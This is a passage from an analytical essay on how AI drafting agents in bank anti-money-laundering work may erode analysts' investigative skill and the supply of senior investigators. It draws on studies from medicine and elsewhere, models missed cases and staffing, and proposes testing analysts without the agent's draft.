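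With the robot, the surgeon no longer had a reason to let residents help, though they were as able as before. Junior analysts could lose practice in the same way, because a senior investigator who used to need someone to pull the records can now get them from a drafting agent. This is an inference from surgery, but it depends on the fairly ordinary fact that beginners in a workplace get practice mainly because somebody needs the work done.

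Beane's findings also suggest that if a bank did nothing, a few determined juniors would probably teach themselves, perhaps by rebuilding closed cases from the original records to see if they reached the same answer. They would become good investigators, and managers might take their success as proof that the system works. The other juniors would have the same job title but much less skill. Data protection rules may stop even the determined juniors, since banks restrict who can open a customer's file without a business reason.

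Some surgeons think worries like this tend to pass. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, remembers fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He now says that 15 or 20 years later "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can handle many complications with the newer techniques (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

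This is one surgeon's recollection, but he has a point. Agents may become reliable enough that some investigative skills are no longer worth teaching, just as few accountants need to do long division on paper. But it is hard to know when that has happened, and a bank still needs people who can recognize its agent's mistakes until it knows how often the agent is wrong.

### What students learn from a fluent answer

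Chatbots are more like the agents that banks use than polyp detectors are, because they also write the explanation. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) discuss how this may affect medical training. Besides deskilling and never-skilling, they describe mis-skilling, or learning something false while believing you have learned it properly. The false lesson about invoices in the garden furniture case is an example.

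Their paper mainly proposes a theory, but it cites some early evidence. In a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues, medical students made less accurate diagnoses after reading misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Preiksaitis (2026) describes a second-year resident who produced an AI-written note that was "flawless" in structure and detail but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A money laundering reporting officer could easily have the same problem with a well-written case narrative.

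The experiment shows that a bad explanation can mislead a student at the time, but not that the harm lasts. One resident's difficulty doesn't prove never-skilling either, since young doctors struggled to explain their notes long before AI. But trainees already use these tools widely. In a survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI for tasks such as clinical decisions, writing and research, while 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Some teaching hospitals are responding. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health examines every AI tool before its trainees can use it.

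### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

An older experiment tested how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave them some reason to trust it. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

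| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly, though even they were wrong more than half the time. A bank that assessed its analysts only on cases where the agent was right could therefore conclude that juniors were as good as seniors.

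The experiment took place in a single sitting, so it shows automation bias, not a loss of skill. Its AI was also wrong much more often than a hospital would accept. But it suggests why skill matters when people check an AI's work. If reviewers need experience to resist a wrong suggestion, and analysts who approve drafts never gain that experience, they may stay in the top row of the table for years. Telling them about the risk may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

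People can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than today's. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 would have done better on average by submitting its answers unchanged. A bank shouldn't assume that a human reviewer always improves a good draft.

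### How far this applies to investigators

Finding a polyp depends mostly on perception. The doctor has a second or two to notice a slight bump before the camera moves on, so a small lapse in attention is enough to miss it. An investigator may spend hours on a case and can go back to any record. Investigators also rely on knowledge, such as how an honest importer pays its suppliers, that probably doesn't fade in three months. So even if the Polish doctors did get worse that quickly, investigators may decline more slowly.

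On the other hand, endoscopists give up much less of their job to the AI than analysts who approve an agent's draft. Endoscopists still do the examination themselves and see the whole video, whether or not the AI draws a box on it. The analysts see the evidence that the agent chose and may never open the rest. The colonoscopy studies therefore can't rule out a much larger loss of skill among investigators, particularly beginners. Beane's residents and the radiologists with wrong suggestions are better comparisons, because the residents lost practice and the radiologists had to reject a ready-made answer.

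Doctors also learn more about the results of their work than investigators, who seldom find out whether a suspicion was right. When an endoscopist removes a polyp, the laboratory reports whether it was an adenoma. Endoscopists don't hear about the polyps they missed, except perhaps years later when a patient develops cancer. But adenomas are so common that a hospital can notice when its doctors are finding fewer, even without knowing which patients had one that was missed. The Polish doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of patients, so a few months of records were enough to show a possible decline.

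Cases that a bank should report are much rarer among its alerts than adenomas are among colonoscopy patients. If one alert in 200 were such a case, a set of 648 alerts, the number of AI-free colonoscopies in the later Polish group, would contain about three. If the analysts caught all three one quarter and two the next, the bank couldn't tell whether their skill had declined or the difference was due to chance.

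## Working out what skill loss does to the human check and to the supply of seniors

A bank may be unable to see from its case records whether its analysts are losing skill, but it can work out how much harm the loss would do. The harm depends on the agent miss rate, which is the share of reportable cases that the agent's draft wrongly recommends closing, and on the catch rate, which is the share of those mistakes that the human reviewer corrects:

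missed cases = reportable cases × agent miss rate × (1 − catch rate)

No bank appears to publish how often its AI agent wrongly recommends closing a case or how often reviewers catch the mistake, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a large bank has 1,000 reportable cases a year, and its agent wrongly recommends closing 20% of them, or 200. The reviewers catch 60% of these mistakes, and the bank misses the other 80 cases.

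The bank then installs a better agent that makes half as many mistakes. If the reviewers stay as good as they were, the bank misses only 40 cases. But if their catch rate falls to 20%, the bank misses no fewer cases than it did at the start. Its managers would see faster work and no worse results, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Later, launderers take up a new typology that the agent doesn't recognise, and its miss rate jumps to 60%.

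| Situation | Agent's wrong closures | Catch rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, skilled reviewers | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Better agent, skilled reviewers | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Better agent, weaker reviewers | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| New typology, weaker reviewers | 600 | 20% | 480 |
| New typology, skilled reviewers | 600 | 60% | 240 |

The lost skill costs the bank 240 cases in the year when it most needs its reviewers.

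This example is extreme, since a single typology would rarely change the miss rate for every kind of case. If the new typology made up only a tenth of reportable cases, and the agent still missed 10% of the rest, the bank would miss 120 cases with the weaker reviewers and 60 with the skilled ones. The example may also overstate how much the skilled reviewers would catch, because people who catch 60% of familiar mistakes may catch fewer unfamiliar ones.

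Evidence from learners, pilots, accountants and doctors makes a fall in investigators' catch rate plausible, though nobody has measured one. Alert quotas and the rarity of true cases can also lower the catch rate, even in a skilled team.

### Why the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch

A better agent also changes which mistakes the reviewers see. Suppose that half of the original agent's 200 wrong closures were easy to spot, perhaps because the draft gave a wrong total, and the reviewers caught 90 of those 100. The other 100 resembled the garden furniture importer's case, with correct facts and a bad conclusion, and the reviewers caught 30. Overall, they caught 120 of the 200, or 60%.

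If the new agent stops making the easy mistakes, its miss rate halves. The reviewers still catch 30 of the 100 hard ones, so the bank misses 70 cases. A manager who expected the catch rate to stay at 60% would have predicted 40. The catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30% although no reviewer has become less skilled, so a bank should compare catch rates only on mistakes of similar difficulty.

The way agents investigate may also hide some of their mistakes. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace money through cryptocurrency networks, describes one that works in rounds. In each round, a language model chooses what to look up next based on what it has found so far. When it decides to stop, it submits the transfers it selected as relevant and its reason for stopping. If such an agent passes over an important transfer in an early round, it may never come back to it. A reviewer who reads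 only the submission would see little sign of another trail to follow.

The agent's stated reasons can also mislead a reviewer. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, warn that a language model's explanation of its decision on an alert may not reflect how it reached that decision. Among other checks, they propose making a small, plausible change to the facts and seeing whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. In the importer's case, a tester could remove the two invoices from the file. If the agent still recommended closing the case, the invoices were probably not the basis for its recommendation, and a reviewer who had carefully verified them would have checked the wrong thing.

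### How well general models investigate

The best public evidence on the kinds of mistakes AI makes in this work comes from L1 AML Bench, which the company Bretton AI released in December 2026. According to Randall, the benchmark tested 14 leading models on 79 first-line money laundering investigations. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny.

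The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra 34%. The average pass rate was 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties. The importer's case, with its 14 payers and the freight company, would belong in that group.

Across all models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgment accounted for at least 70% of the wrong decisions. The models often had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and reviewers are likely to find that kind of mistake the hardest to catch. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent customers.

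None of these figures is an agent miss rate. A model could fail a case by documenting the right decision badly, and the 35% of decisions that differed from the analysts' include false alarms as well as wrong closures.

The benchmark also tested general models. An agent that a bank had tuned to its own procedures and combined with extra checks might do much better. Bretton sells AI investigation services to banks, so it gains if banks conclude that a general model isn't enough. If Bretton used the human analysts' decisions as its answer key, as Randall's account suggests, the benchmark would have counted a model's correct answer as an error whenever the analysts were wrong, so it couldn't show whether a model is better than people.

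### Whether skill will matter once agents outperform people

Agents are improving quickly, and a bank might reasonably ask why it should preserve a skill that software will soon have more of. The formula gives this objection some support. The original agent and its skilled reviewers together missed 80 cases in 1,000. Once an agent's own miss rate falls below 8%, the bank misses fewer than 80 in 1,000 even if its reviewers catch nothing.

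Reviewers can also do harm, which the formula leaves out. An agent with a 10% miss rate correctly recommends reporting 900 of the 1,000 cases. Suppose weak reviewers wrongly overrule it on 5% of those, or 45 cases, while catching 20 of its 100 wrong closures. The bank then misses 125 cases, compared with 100 if it had followed the agent.

The old system was also not obviously good at catching launderers. *Quantifying Financial Crime Risk* (2024) cites an estimate by law enforcement officials in the EU that professional money launderers succeed 99% of the time. The figure is rough and reflects the failings of monitoring systems and police forces as well as bank investigators. Even so, a bank that spent its training budget on a better agent might well catch more criminals.

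A common reply is that people have to remain accountable. Radical Compliance's *Thoughts on the AI Job-Pocalypse* argues that a company can't entrust senior compliance decisions to AI, because regulators would be furious about an invented SAR. Banks can't pass the blame to their software. When the Dutch central bank found structural shortcomings in ABN AMRO's checks on some high-risk customers, it fined the bank €8.5 million.

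But someone can be accountable for work without being able to do it. An airline's chief executive is accountable for its safety and usually can't fly a plane. If agents became clearly better than people, a regulator could ask the reporting officer to prove that the agent works, and stop requiring the officer to be able to investigate a case alone. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep a person responsible for the work, but on its own it is a fairly weak reason to maintain that person's investigative skill.

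New typologies are a somewhat better reason. The BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks, reports that stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) have overtaken bitcoin among criminals since 2022. By 2024 they accounted for about 63% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions. An agent that a bank set up in 2021 to look for bitcoin could have missed a lot of this activity, but so could an investigator who trained in 2021 and learned nothing since. A general model that has read about the change may adapt faster than either.

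An agent has more trouble with criminals who study the agent itself. A gang could open several accounts with slightly different cover stories and see which ones the bank questions. Once it found a story that worked, such as seasonal trade backed by two invoices, it could keep using it. Human investigators fall for cover stories too, but a story that fools one may not fool the next. An agent is likely to make the same mistake every time until someone corrects it.

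Many banks may also make the same mistake if their agents use the same few models. In L1 AML Bench, all 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. If the models had failed independently, each with a 28% chance of passing any case, only about one case would have been failed by all 14. Some of the 24 may simply have been hard, or the marking may have been too strict. But the result suggests that when one model fails a case, the others will often fail it too.

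This limits what a bank can gain by having a second agent check the first. Suppose the first agent wrongly closes 100 cases, and the second normally catches 80% of such mistakes. If the two fail independently, the bank misses 20 cases. If the second agent makes the same mistake in 50 of the cases, it catches 40 of the other 50, and the bank misses 60.

Sixty misses is more than the 40 expected from skilled reviewers but fewer than the 80 expected from weaker ones. A bank whose reviewers have stopped checking properly could therefore improve its results by replacing them with a second agent, even one that shares some of the first agent's blind spots. Software can also check far more cases. In *AI-native managed services for AML*, Bretton promises quality control on every case, compared with 5–15% at a typical outsourcing firm. Bretton still keeps people for the hardest work. When it announced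 a product for level 2 cases, Bretton (2026) called an experienced investigator's judgment "the most valuable asset" in them, though it was selling the product to those investigators' employers.

The best reason to keep some skilled people is that a bank has to know how good its agent is. If the agent's miss rate has fallen below 8%, the bank can stop worrying about its reviewers, but somebody has to measure that rate and notice if it later rises to 60%. The bank can't wait for missed crimes to come to light on their own. It needs people who can reinvestigate a sample of closed cases from the original records and reach the right answer more reliably than the agent did, or it will have to rely on the vendor's claims about the agent's accuracy.

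This takes far fewer people than reviewing every draft, so the objection is a fairly strong argument against keeping a large team of reviewers for their own sake, but a much weaker one against keeping a small group of excellent investigators. Even a small group loses people every year, and the bank has to replace them.

### How many juniors it takes to produce a senior

Radical Compliance asks who will manage a bank's money laundering compliance in 2035 if AI has replaced the junior analysts by 2027. A simple model helps answer this question.

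Suppose a bank needs four new senior investigators a year and it takes five years to train one. Each year 15% of the juniors leave, and half of those who stay for all five years turn out to be suited to senior work. These figures are invented too, and a manager should replace them with the bank's own. The calculation is:

new seniors = entrants × 0.85⁵ × suited share

Of 18 people who join the bank in the same year, about eight are still there five years later. Half of those eight are suited to senior work, which gives the bank its four seniors.

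Suppose the bank buys an agent and takes on only six juniors a year. Fewer than three of them last five years, and on average 1.3 become seniors. The agent may also affect what share of those who stay are suited. If juniors who spend five years approving drafts are half as likely to develop the judgment they need, that share falls from a half to a quarter, and the bank needs about 36 entrants to produce four seniors.

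| Entrants a year | Suited share of those who stay | New seniors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Half | 4.0 |
| 6 | Half | 1.3 |
| 18 | A quarter | 2.0 |
| 36 | A quarter | 4.0 |
| 6 | A quarter | 0.7 |

Nobody knows whether approving drafts would really halve the suited share.

No single improvement in how the bank handles its six entrants would produce enough seniors. If none of them ever left, it would get three seniors a year. If 15% left each year but everyone who stayed was suited, it would get 2.7. If the agent shortened juniors' training from five years to three, it would get 1.8. Combining these improvements could be enough, but the combined effect would have to be very large.

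The bank might also need fewer seniors. If agents do two-thirds of seniors' former work, six entrants a year may be enough. A reduced need for seniors is the most important assumption in the model, and a bank that cuts its intake is making it, even if nobody has written it down. The safest test is to count the difficult cases seniors still handle after the bank adopts the agent, because a bank that clears alerts faster could easily end up with more escalations.

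### Why the shortage appears years late

If the bank cuts its intake from 18 to six in 2026, it saves money immediately. It still gets four new seniors a year through 2030, because the people due for promotion by then joined between 2021 and 2025. The smaller 2026 intake is due for promotion in 2031.

Suppose the bank has 20 senior investigators and a fifth of them leave each year, which is four people at first. From 2031 it gains only 1.3 new seniors a year to replace them. It has about 15 seniors by the end of 2032 and about 11 by the end of 2035. If managers notice the problem in 2032 and go back to hiring 18 juniors that year, those juniors won't be ready until 2037. By the end of 2036 the bank has about ten seniors, half the original number, and they have to train three times as many juniors as a few years before.

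The bank could hire seniors from its competitors, which might be easy if it were the only bank cutting its intake. This would work badly if competitors cut theirs at the same time, as they probably would if they had bought similar agents for similar reasons.

Catrinescu reaches a similar date with a more elaborate model of a firm that adopts AI. In the main version, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of seniors. The loss is 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its ability to do the work that AI can't do falls much faster and is down 41% by 2035. The dates depend on an assumed rate of adoption, and the whole model depends on the assumption that people become experts only by practising without AI on work that matters.

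In Catrinescu's model, firms employ fewer juniors at first, with the low point in 2027 in every version that has one. They then give juniors with AI some of the work that seniors used to do, because juniors cost about a third as much. The junior share of the workforce rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. A bank could therefore have plenty of juniors and still run out of people who can replace its seniors, as in the row of the table where 18 entrants produce only two such people.

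### What banks are doing with junior jobs

The clearest figures for anti-money-laundering staff come from the Netherlands. In October 2025, the newspaper Financieele Dagblad reported that the big Dutch banks expected to shed about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI took over routine work, according to DutchNews' *ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs in latest banking sector shake-up* (2025). That is about a fifth of the roughly 13,000 people who worked in those departments.

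ABN AMRO plans to cut a net 5,200 full-time posts across the whole bank between 2024 and 2028. Its chief executive said positions in areas including customer service, operations and money laundering checks could fall by up to 35% (Brussels Signal, 2025).

Cutting staff by a fifth can reduce hiring as sharply as the invented bank's cut from 18 entrants to six. Suppose a department of 100 people loses 15 each year and normally hires 15 to replace them. To shrink by ten a year without dismissing anyone, it hires only five, so its intake falls by two-thirds. The Dutch banks may use redundancies instead, and the reports don't give the number of junior jobs among the cuts. But not replacing people who leave is usually the easiest way to cut staff, and it mainly affects people who would otherwise have been hired.

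Firms in the UK seem to be doing some of this. The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* found that employment in financial services fell by 5% in 2025, after hardly changing for many years. Firms were still hiring specialists but had become less likely to replace leavers. The report also found that early-career employment rose by 2.5%, largely because of apprenticeships. British finance firms as a whole had therefore not stopped taking on beginners, though the figure doesn't show how many of them were learning to investigate.

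In May 2026 the Financial Services Skills Commission estimated that agents could automate 42% of compliance monitoring functions, according to eFinancialCareers' *How AI is changing financial services compliance*. It also thought mass job losses were unlikely soon, because people would increasingly oversee agents and criticise their work. The commission's *A Workforce Transformed* calls on employers, educators and government to redesign the routes into the industry so that people still gain the experience they need to lead it. Beginners who go straight into overseeing agents will have to criticise work they have never done themselves.

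Individual banks have announced larger cuts in 2026, mostly outside compliance. Standard Chartered plans to cut 7,000 roles over four years. Barclays said in October that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, while expanding its use of AI. Its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, who warned against blaming AI for all of the Barclays cuts, since the bank was also cutting costs and modernising its technology.

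*AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026) cites an April 2026 New York Times report that six of the largest US banks shed about 15,000 employees between them while their profits rose. All six gave AI some of the credit. In July, *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reported that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. A week earlier, *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) had reported that the companies using AI most were generally also recruiting more people. Both reports can be true, because a growing bank can hire engineers while it freezes the recruitment of analysts.

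Consultancies that advise banks mostly expect teams with fewer juniors. Oliver Wyman's *5 steps to a next-generation bank chief compliance officer* suggests that compliance departments may need to replace "hordes of junior staffers" with leaner teams with more senior managers. The plan is sensible for the first bank to try it, but it doesn't explain where senior managers will come from in the 2030s. In PwC's *FS leaders on their AI ambitions and workforce readiness*, nearly eight in ten financial services leaders expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20% over five years. Far fewer had redesigned recruitment and staff development to account for having fewer entry-level workers.

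### Junior hiring in other sectors

Catrinescu collects several figures from the wider economy that show a similar tilt towards experienced workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The difference came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, which would also be the easiest way for a bank to shrink its level 1 team.

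The job site Indeed found that advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US were down 7.5% in May 2026 from a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were up 14.7%. The remaining entry-level jobs may also be changing. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that "seniorised" entry-level roles in fields exposed to AI had grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles had declined. A bank that advertises for a beginner with a senior's judgment is relying on another employer to have trained them.

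The evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring is mixed. American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates from that year's class, although the previous autumn they had expected to hire fewer. The European Central Bank attributes the weak market for young workers in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy, and the OECD thinks language models have played a limited part in young people's difficulties in the job market. But a bank that hired only six juniors in 2026 will have the same shortage of seniors in 2031 whether the reason was a weak economy or an AI agent.

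## Testing investigators without the draft

Banks usually count how many cases their analysts finish, how many drafts they approve and how many files pass quality checks. An agent can improve all three figures while the analysts get worse at investigating, because it writes quickly and its files look complete. A quality team that rereads closed alerts is therefore partly grading the agent's work.

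Evaluations of drafting agents have the same gap. In a study by Naik and colleagues, six investigators judged Co-Investigator AI's drafts up to 87% complete for some types of crime, but nobody tested how well the investigators worked without the drafts.

### Why good work with AI reveals little about skill

An experiment with the board game Othello shows that assisted work can be a misleading measure of unassisted skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave 111 people a chat assistant for an endgame puzzle and had another 100 play it alone. The assisted players finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for the others. Both groups then played two similar puzzles without help, and the gap shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance.

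Among the assisted players, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). One player typed "Where?!", then "now?" four times, and won after a 68-second conversation. That player scored well below the median when playing alone. Another asked the assistant about general principles, lost badly and complained that the assistant was unhelpful. This player then tied for the best unassisted score in the study.

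Ranking those two players by their assisted results would have put them in the wrong order. But they were playing a board game and chose how to use the assistant, so the correlation may not hold in a bank.

Asking analysts how they are doing won't show whether they have lost skill. After playing alone, people who had previously had the assistant rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for the others, although they hadn't clearly played better. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus and set them maths problems. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, and people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The study had no control group and at most 36 people in each round, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence. People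 can also be wrong about how much they use AI. Wu and colleagues excluded eight of their 150 recruits whose reported AI use didn't match the logs.

Logs of what analysts type to an agent are more useful. Othello players who explained their own reasoning in at least 40% of their messages later beat the people who had never had the assistant, by 1.8 discs a game. But messages are hard to classify well. "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" counts as explaining your reasoning, yet messages like it made the assistant much more likely to just give the answer. Fan argues that usage records can show what people produce with AI, but not whether they are becoming more capable without it.

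### What edit and override rates can show

The override rate is the share of drafts whose recommendation the reviewer changes. Deloitte warns that a steady fall in this rate may be a sign of automation bias, though a better agent would cause the same fall.

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewers correct 60 of those, for an override rate of 6%. A year later, the rate is 3% on another 1,000 cases. The agent may now make only 50 mistakes, and the reviewers still correct 60% of them, or 30. Or the agent may still make 100 mistakes, and the reviewers now correct only 30. The override rate is the same in both situations, but the bank lets through 20 mistakes in the first and 70 in the second.

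A rising rate can also mislead, because reviewers told to challenge more drafts can meet the target by overruling good ones. Edit rates are harder to interpret because many edits just fix the wording. Deloitte also recommends tracking the quality of challenges, which is a better idea. For example, a reviewer who writes that the freight company was registered after the date of its first invoice has clearly checked the company register.

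A record of reviewers' challenges to AI drafts leaves out the mistakes that nobody challenged. Reinvestigating a random sample of approved cases would uncover some of them, but only a test without the draft would show whether the reviewers could have built the cases themselves.

### Running the test

1. Choose closed cases on which experienced investigators agree about the right decision. About half should be reportable. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, puts the share of alerts that lead to a report at 2–10%. In a realistic set with 5% reportable cases, an analyst who closed everything would score 95%.
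2. Remove the draft and everything else the agent produced, including its summaries, its risk scores and its selection of records. Disguise the customer, so that nobody can look up how the case ended.
3. Have analysts investigate from the raw records, under supervision and without any other AI. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, where students' results after ChatGPT's release fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones.
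4. Score each of the six judgments separately, as well as the final decision. The markers shouldn't know who the analyst is or when they joined.
5. Repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps every six months, much as airlines recheck their pilots. Use new cases of similar difficulty.
6. Compare analysts who trained before the agent arrived with those who trained afterwards, using the same cases for both.

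In the garden furniture importer's case, the scoring might look like this:

| Judgment | What the marker looks at | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Framing rival explanations | A list the analyst writes after reading the alert | At least one innocent explanation and one criminal one |
| Choosing evidence | A log of the records the analyst opened or requested | Last spring's statements and the freight company's register entry |
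| Noticing what is missing | The analyst's notes | No payment to a manufacturer |
| Weighing an innocent explanation | The analyst's notes | Reissued invoices would explain the dates but not the 14 payers |
| Deciding on the threshold | The decision, with a confidence level | Escalates the case |
| Writing the reasons | The narrative | States the unexplained facts and what the analyst couldn't find out |

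An analyst who escalates the case only because £310,000 looks like a lot of money gets the decision right but loses most of the other marks. A bank that scored only decisions would not detect the analyst's weak reasoning.

The first round needs an unscored practice case, because an investigator who has read drafts for two years may have forgotten how the search screen works, and the resulting mistakes would look like poor judgment. Repeating the test can also improve scores enough to hide a decline in skill. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the 75 people who never asked for help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects a minute within about an hour. Real investigations six months apart should produce a much smaller practice effect, but some improvement in the second round may still come from familiarity with the test.

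The time of day may also affect test results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI made people more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy on new items immediately afterwards declined over the weeks. Their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. A bank should therefore always test at the same point in the working day, preferably before analysts have opened any drafts.

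### Who sets the answer key

The closest published test of money laundering judgment is in a doctoral thesis, *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, 2023). Ogbeide wrote 12 short descriptions of bank customers, drawing on court proceedings and reports to the UK's financial intelligence unit, and asked experts and novices to decide whether each involved money laundering. Six of the cases had ended in convictions, and Ogbeide scored the answers against the verdicts. The novices gave slightly more correct answers than the experts.

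This result complicates the case for preserving the old apprenticeship. Experienced staff may not have learned much, since investigators rarely find out whether they were right. If so, AI agents have less skill to erode. A bank whose senior investigators score no better than its juniors should take this possibility seriously.

However, a verdict is a poor way to score investigators, whose job is to judge whether activity is suspicious. One of the descriptions concerns a company that took in $3.7 million in cash through more than 400 transactions and sent it abroad, mainly to a currency exchange business in Pakistan. The real case ended without a conviction, so an expert who called it laundering was marked wrong, although many banks would want to look more closely at that customer. Each description was only a paragraph long, and the participants didn't have to decide which records to open.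 The thesis therefore tested how people judge a summary, which is closer to reading a draft than to investigating.

Verdicts are too rare and slow to supply many test cases, so a panel of experienced investigators will usually have to set the answer key. For *RiskTagger* (2025), a system that rates cryptocurrency accounts for laundering risk, human experts chose the right answers by majority vote because they considered the judgment subjective. The software matched the majority vote on 95 of 113 accounts, but that figure doesn't measure how often the experts agreed with each other.

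No published study appears to have measured how often money laundering investigators agree about the same file. Evidence from related work suggests they would often disagree. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, examined reports from people who were about to deal with property they suspected was criminal. It found that 15% of those made between October 2015 and March 2017 didn't meet the threshold of suspicion, according to the Law Gazette, though the people who filed them presumably thought they did. The figure leaves out disagreements about cases that nobody reported. *Weighted Noise*, a study of American bank supervision, found that examiners disagree partly because they treat even fairly objective issues as subjective.

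If three experts on a panel are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. They agree unanimously on only 52% of cases, but they are right about 98% of those. Real experts make overlapping mistakes, especially if they trained at the same bank, so these accuracy figures are optimistic.

A bank could score decisions only on the unanimous cases and use the disputed ones to test whether analysts found the important facts. Discarding the disputed cases would make the test too easy, and skill loss may show up mainly on hard cases, as it did among auditors.

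The panel members should work from the records, without the agent's draft, and write down their answers before they talk to each other. At least one should come from outside the bank. In Ogbeide's polls, practitioners most often judged the accuracy of their own assessments by their organisation's policies and procedures, so an in-house panel may mark how well analysts follow the manual. The bank should also set the answer key for as many cases as it can while it still has senior staff who learned the job without AI agents.

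### Adding drafts with known errors

Investigating and reviewing are different skills, and a bank that relies on people to check an agent needs to know how well they do each. Hümmer and colleagues suggest testing how well people verify AI work by giving them deliberately wrong solutions. A bank can test both skills with the same closed cases. For each case, it randomly picks some analysts to investigate from the raw records and gives the others a draft with a known error.

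Suppose 70% of the analysts who investigate the importer from scratch discover that the freight company was founded after the date on its first invoice, but only 30% of those given the flawed draft do. The two groups should be equally skilled, so the draft probably caused the difference. If the figure is 30% in both groups, telling reviewers to read drafts more carefully won't help much, because most of them wouldn't have found the problem on their own.

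The errors should include wrong totals, bad conclusions from correct facts, and missing evidence. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes in dentistry and medicine, reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot. But the review also cites a finding that checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A bank should plant only omissions that its analysts usually avoid when they work from the records. The first part of the test will show which ones those are. In the hospital study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 AI drafts and found six omissions. When doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. The researchers also found one draft that recorded treatment nobody had given. Of the six doctors who worked with it, only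 the least experienced left the invented treatment in. This fits the idea that experience protects against bad drafts, but it is a single error.

Most of the test drafts have to be correct. Otherwise analysts will soon expect errors, and someone who rejects everything will get a high score. If one draft in ten is wrong, an analyst who reviews 60 drafts sees six errors. At 20 drafts a day that is three days' work, which the bank could spread through the normal queue over several months. The bank should tell analysts beforehand that some drafts are tests, and make sure a test draft can't affect a real customer.

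### How many cases it takes

Suppose analysts who used to get 80% of decisions right now get 65%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates and p as their average, the number of case judgments it needs in each round is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

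This comes to about 138, or 23 analysts with six cases each. At an assumed two hours a case, each analyst would spend 12 hours on a round.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but six answers from the same analyst tend to be good or bad together. To allow for this, the bank can multiply n by 1 + (cases per analyst − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between analysts. Nobody has published ρ for investigators. If it is 0.1, the bank needs 1.5 times as many judgments, and if it is 0.2, it needs twice as many.

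| Fall in correct decisions | Judgments per round | Analysts, six cases each | Analysts if ρ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 65% | 138 | 23 | 35 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 49 | 74 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 183 | 274 |

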